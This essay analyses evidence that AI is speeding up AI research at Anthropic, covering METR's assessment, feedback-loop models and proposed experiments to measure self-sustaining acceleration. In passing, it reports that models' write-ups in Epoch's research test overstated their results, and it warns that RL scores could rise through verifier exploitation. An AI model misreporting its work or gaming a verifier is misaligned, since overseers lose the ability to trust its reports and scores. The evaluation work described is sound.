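Asking staff how much faster they work is less reliable still. Anthropic's staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls in October, and on average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noted that respondents to such surveys are often poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no".

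A twelvefold gain for each researcher is compatible with a doubled pace for the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, attributes progress to better algorithms and more training compute, and the growth of compute has not sped up. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speedup in algorithms.

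Finding better algorithms also takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments stays on its old trend, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra adjusts for the easy ideas that faster research has already used up and gets about ten times. This is close to the staff's own figure of twelve, but both numbers are so rough that their agreement is only weak support. If Tadepalli is right that growth in research compute sped up too, the required gain in labour is smaller.

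### Faster work without better ideas

AI agents have done much worse at research when people did not choose the direction for them. In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

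In July, Kirgis and colleagues had reported a similar finding in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

Neither test contradicts METR's estimate. One of Anthropic's researchers told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Suppose the code for an experiment takes two days to write and the result takes one day to interpret, so a researcher can test seven ideas in 21 working days. If AI cuts the coding to a quarter of a day, the researcher can test about 17. If the same share of ideas works, the researcher finds about 2.4 times as many improvements, even though AI supplied none of the ideas.

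This kind of gain has a limit. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could test only 21 ideas, three times as many as before. To go further, AI would have to interpret the results or choose better ideas, which the agents in the Epoch and Kirgis experiments did poorly. METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

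However, both experiments are small, and the models they tested are no longer the best. Evaluators would need to repeat Epoch's test with each new generation of models, using a method that humans discovered after the models' training data ends. If the models' share of the human gain rose from 15% to 50% and then passed 100%, it would be hard to argue that models lack research judgement.

### Why a doubled pace can still fade

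Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. The threshold is useful for safety, but it doesn't measure whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

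The Epoch index rises in a straight line when compute and algorithmic efficiency grow exponentially, so a line twice as steep means faster exponential growth. The line has to keep bending upwards for progress to keep speeding up.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort has to triple every year for algorithms to become three times as efficient each year. On that estimate, doubling the pace would mean efficiency triples twice a year, a ninefold gain, so effort would have to grow ninefold a year too. If staff and chips continued to triple every year, AI would have to triple their productivity every year, so even a steady doubled pace would need more and more help from AI.

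If AI triples research productivity only once, progress speeds up and then falls back to its old rate as ideas get harder to find. If AI triples productivity again every year, progress stays at double its old rate, but only as long as staff and chips also keep tripling. This requires a loop strength of only 0.5, because each ninefold gain in efficiency has to raise research productivity threefold.

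Cotra thinks the gains may well compound, and that a simple extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. Tom Davidson draws a more cautious conclusion from the same assessment. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links:

- More capable models supply more research labour.
- More labour increases total research effort.
- More effort produces more capable models.

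The first link now looks much stronger to Davidson, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour. The last looks a little stronger. On the middle link, a doubled pace without more growth in compute would rule out the view that a shortage of chips makes extra labour almost useless. But Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, and some algorithms may only emerge when training runs get larger. Davidson concludes that it "still could go either way".

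The conclusion about the middle link depends on the outcome of the dispute with Tadepalli. Davidson assumes that only labour sped up. If Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, the doubled pace is much weaker evidence of what labour can do when chips are scarce. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the details are redacted.

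### Holding the outside inputs fixed

The definition of self-sustaining acceleration suggests a direct test. A company, or a separate team within one, would stop adding people, chips and human data, then track how long its algorithms take to double in efficiency.

In a simple version of the ideas-get-harder model, each doubling makes the next one twice as hard and improvements feed back immediately. For every month of the freeze, the doubling time changes by 0.69 × (1 − s) months, where s is the strength of the loop. The table uses an initial doubling time of four months.

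| Loop strength | Doubling time after 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.3 months | 10.7 months |
| 0.6 | 5.7 months | 7.3 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1.2 | 3.2 months | 2.3 months |

The doubling time should lengthen if sceptics such as Naam are right, and shorten if those who expect an explosion from software alone are right. All four loops start at the same speed, so we could not distinguish them by measuring the current pace.

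No leading company is likely to stop buying chips for a year, but one could give a separate team a fixed allocation of chips. The team would have to use only the models it improved itself, because new models from the rest of the company would be an outside input. The allocation would also have to stay fixed for several generations of models, because a better algorithm helps little until a model trained with it starts doing research.

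The result could mislead in either direction. The team might seem to accelerate in the first months because it was working through ideas it already had. Later, it might slow down only because it had too few chips to detect improvements that appear in large training runs. A slowdown in a small team would therefore be weaker evidence than a speed-up that lasted several generations.

### Ten rounds and a control group

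The data loop is easier to test because the training method stays the same. Developers would run about ten rounds with equal compute in each, adding no human-written problems or answers and no stronger outside models. They would also train a control copy with ordinary RL on the original problems, using the same total compute. If the control did as well, the repeated rounds would have had no advantage over ordinary RL with the same compute.

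Ten rounds would make it much easier than three to tell whether gains are shrinking. Suppose a score rises by 5 points in the first round. If each later gain is 10% smaller than the last, the total gain after three rounds is 13.6 points, compared with 15 for steady gains. Noise in the tests could easily hide that difference. After ten rounds, the total gains are 33 and 50 points.

The developers also need a measure with no upper limit, since a percentage score must level off near 100. They could measure how much extra compute the original method would need to match each round's model. Sceptics predict that this advantage will stop growing after a few rounds, as the gains in R-Zero did. Someone who expects runaway growth should predict that the advantage will grow by at least the same factor each round.

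At the chip prices used earlier, ten rounds of RL on a model with 100 billion weights in use would cost about $10 million, and the control would cost the same. Leading companies could easily afford this, and a university could run the experiment on a smaller model. But a small model leveling off doesn't show that a large one would. A rising score could come from the model exploiting the verifier, so the final tests need a stricter verifier that wasn't used in training.

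After the last round of training, experts could write tasks whose answers are hard to check, such as giving legal advice or planning a research project. The models would attempt the tasks, and the experts would compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If a later model's answers were no better than the starting model's, the data loop would have produced only a narrow gain. If the answers kept improving from round to round, that would be much better evidence of broad progress than the mixed transfer results published so far.

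With 500 tasks, the share of comparisons that a model wins has a standard error of about two percentage points. Such a test could detect a win rate of 55%, but not small differences between one round and the next. Most expert-made tasks currently cost $200 to $2,000 each, so the set would cost between $100,000 and $1 million, and developers could not safely reuse it once a model had trained on it.

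Experts can also prefer an answer because it is well written. A better way to measure research plans is to carry out a random sample of them and see which ones lead to improvements. This is slow and uses compute, but it tests the judgement that Lambert and Reed think AI lacks.

### Giving some projects more labour and others more chips

Whitfill and Wu's estimates from company records did not settle whether AI labour can replace compute. A company could find out by randomly assigning research projects to receive extra AI labour, extra chips, both, or neither.

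The extra labour would have to be large to reveal the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Suppose a group of projects would normally find ten improvements, and labour and compute have equal weight. With four times the labour and the same compute, the projects would find about 16 improvements if the elasticity is 0.5, 20 if it is 1, and 22 or 23 if it is 2. Chance alone could move each figure by four or five. With ten times the labour, the figures would be about 18, 32 and 43, which are much easier to distinguish.

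People who expect compute to be a bottleneck predict that extra labour will achieve little by itself but a lot if chips are added too. Their opponents predict a large gain from labour alone. Leading companies can already run enough agents to test these predictions, although they would have to withhold useful resources from some projects to do it.

The groups would also have to keep their discoveries to themselves until the end. If a project with many agents finds a better algorithm and every other group adopts it, the measured effect of labour will be too small. A short trial could also miss changes in how teams work. Researchers who suddenly have ten times the labour may at first use it to run the same kinds of experiment, and only later learn to replace large experiments with careful small ones. A month-long experiment could therefore make compute look like a more serious bottleneck than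 it is.

### Figures the companies already have

Some of the missing evidence needs no experiment. Cunningham's team could estimate the strength of the loop much better with a few figures that companies already record or could easily collect:

- how fast algorithms improve each year, at small and large scale
- how research compute divides between experiments, training data and running AI researchers
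- how staff divide their time between coding, choosing experiments and interpreting results
- the date on which each model became available to most employees

The first two would reduce the uncertainty about the return to research and show whether Tadepalli is right about experiments. The division of staff time would show whether AI is taking over decisions or only coding. Internal release dates matter because a model can help build its successor for months before the model itself is public. These dates would put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones on METR's graph.

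Easily available figures that combine several AI companies could mislead. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the total revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total was enough to speed up overall growth, even if neither company grew faster than before. An average of several AI companies' test scores could show the same false acceleration.

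Outsiders can track progress by counting discoveries. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, according to METR's *Notes*. People value discoveries more than test scores, but the count can also rise because companies spend more compute on searching or because more people try. Counting discoveries per unit of compute would come closer to measuring how much AI systems improve by training on their predecessors' data, though this number would fall as the easy problems ran out.

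Benchmarks are becoming less useful for tracking whether AI systems keep improving. Anthropic's are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get most of the answers right. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Without harder tests, an accelerating loop could appear to be levelling off.

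As a practical compromise on secrecy, outside evaluators could repeat METR's assessment every six months with the same method and publish a few aggregate figures, such as the growth of research compute and the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency, without naming any technique. If the pace of progress rose from twice the old rate to three and then five times while research compute stayed on trend, the case for self-sustaining acceleration would be much stronger. If it stayed near twice the old rate while compute grew quickly, the sceptics' explanation would fit better.

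Companies may refuse even this much. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the full assessment without giving it to the company's competitors.
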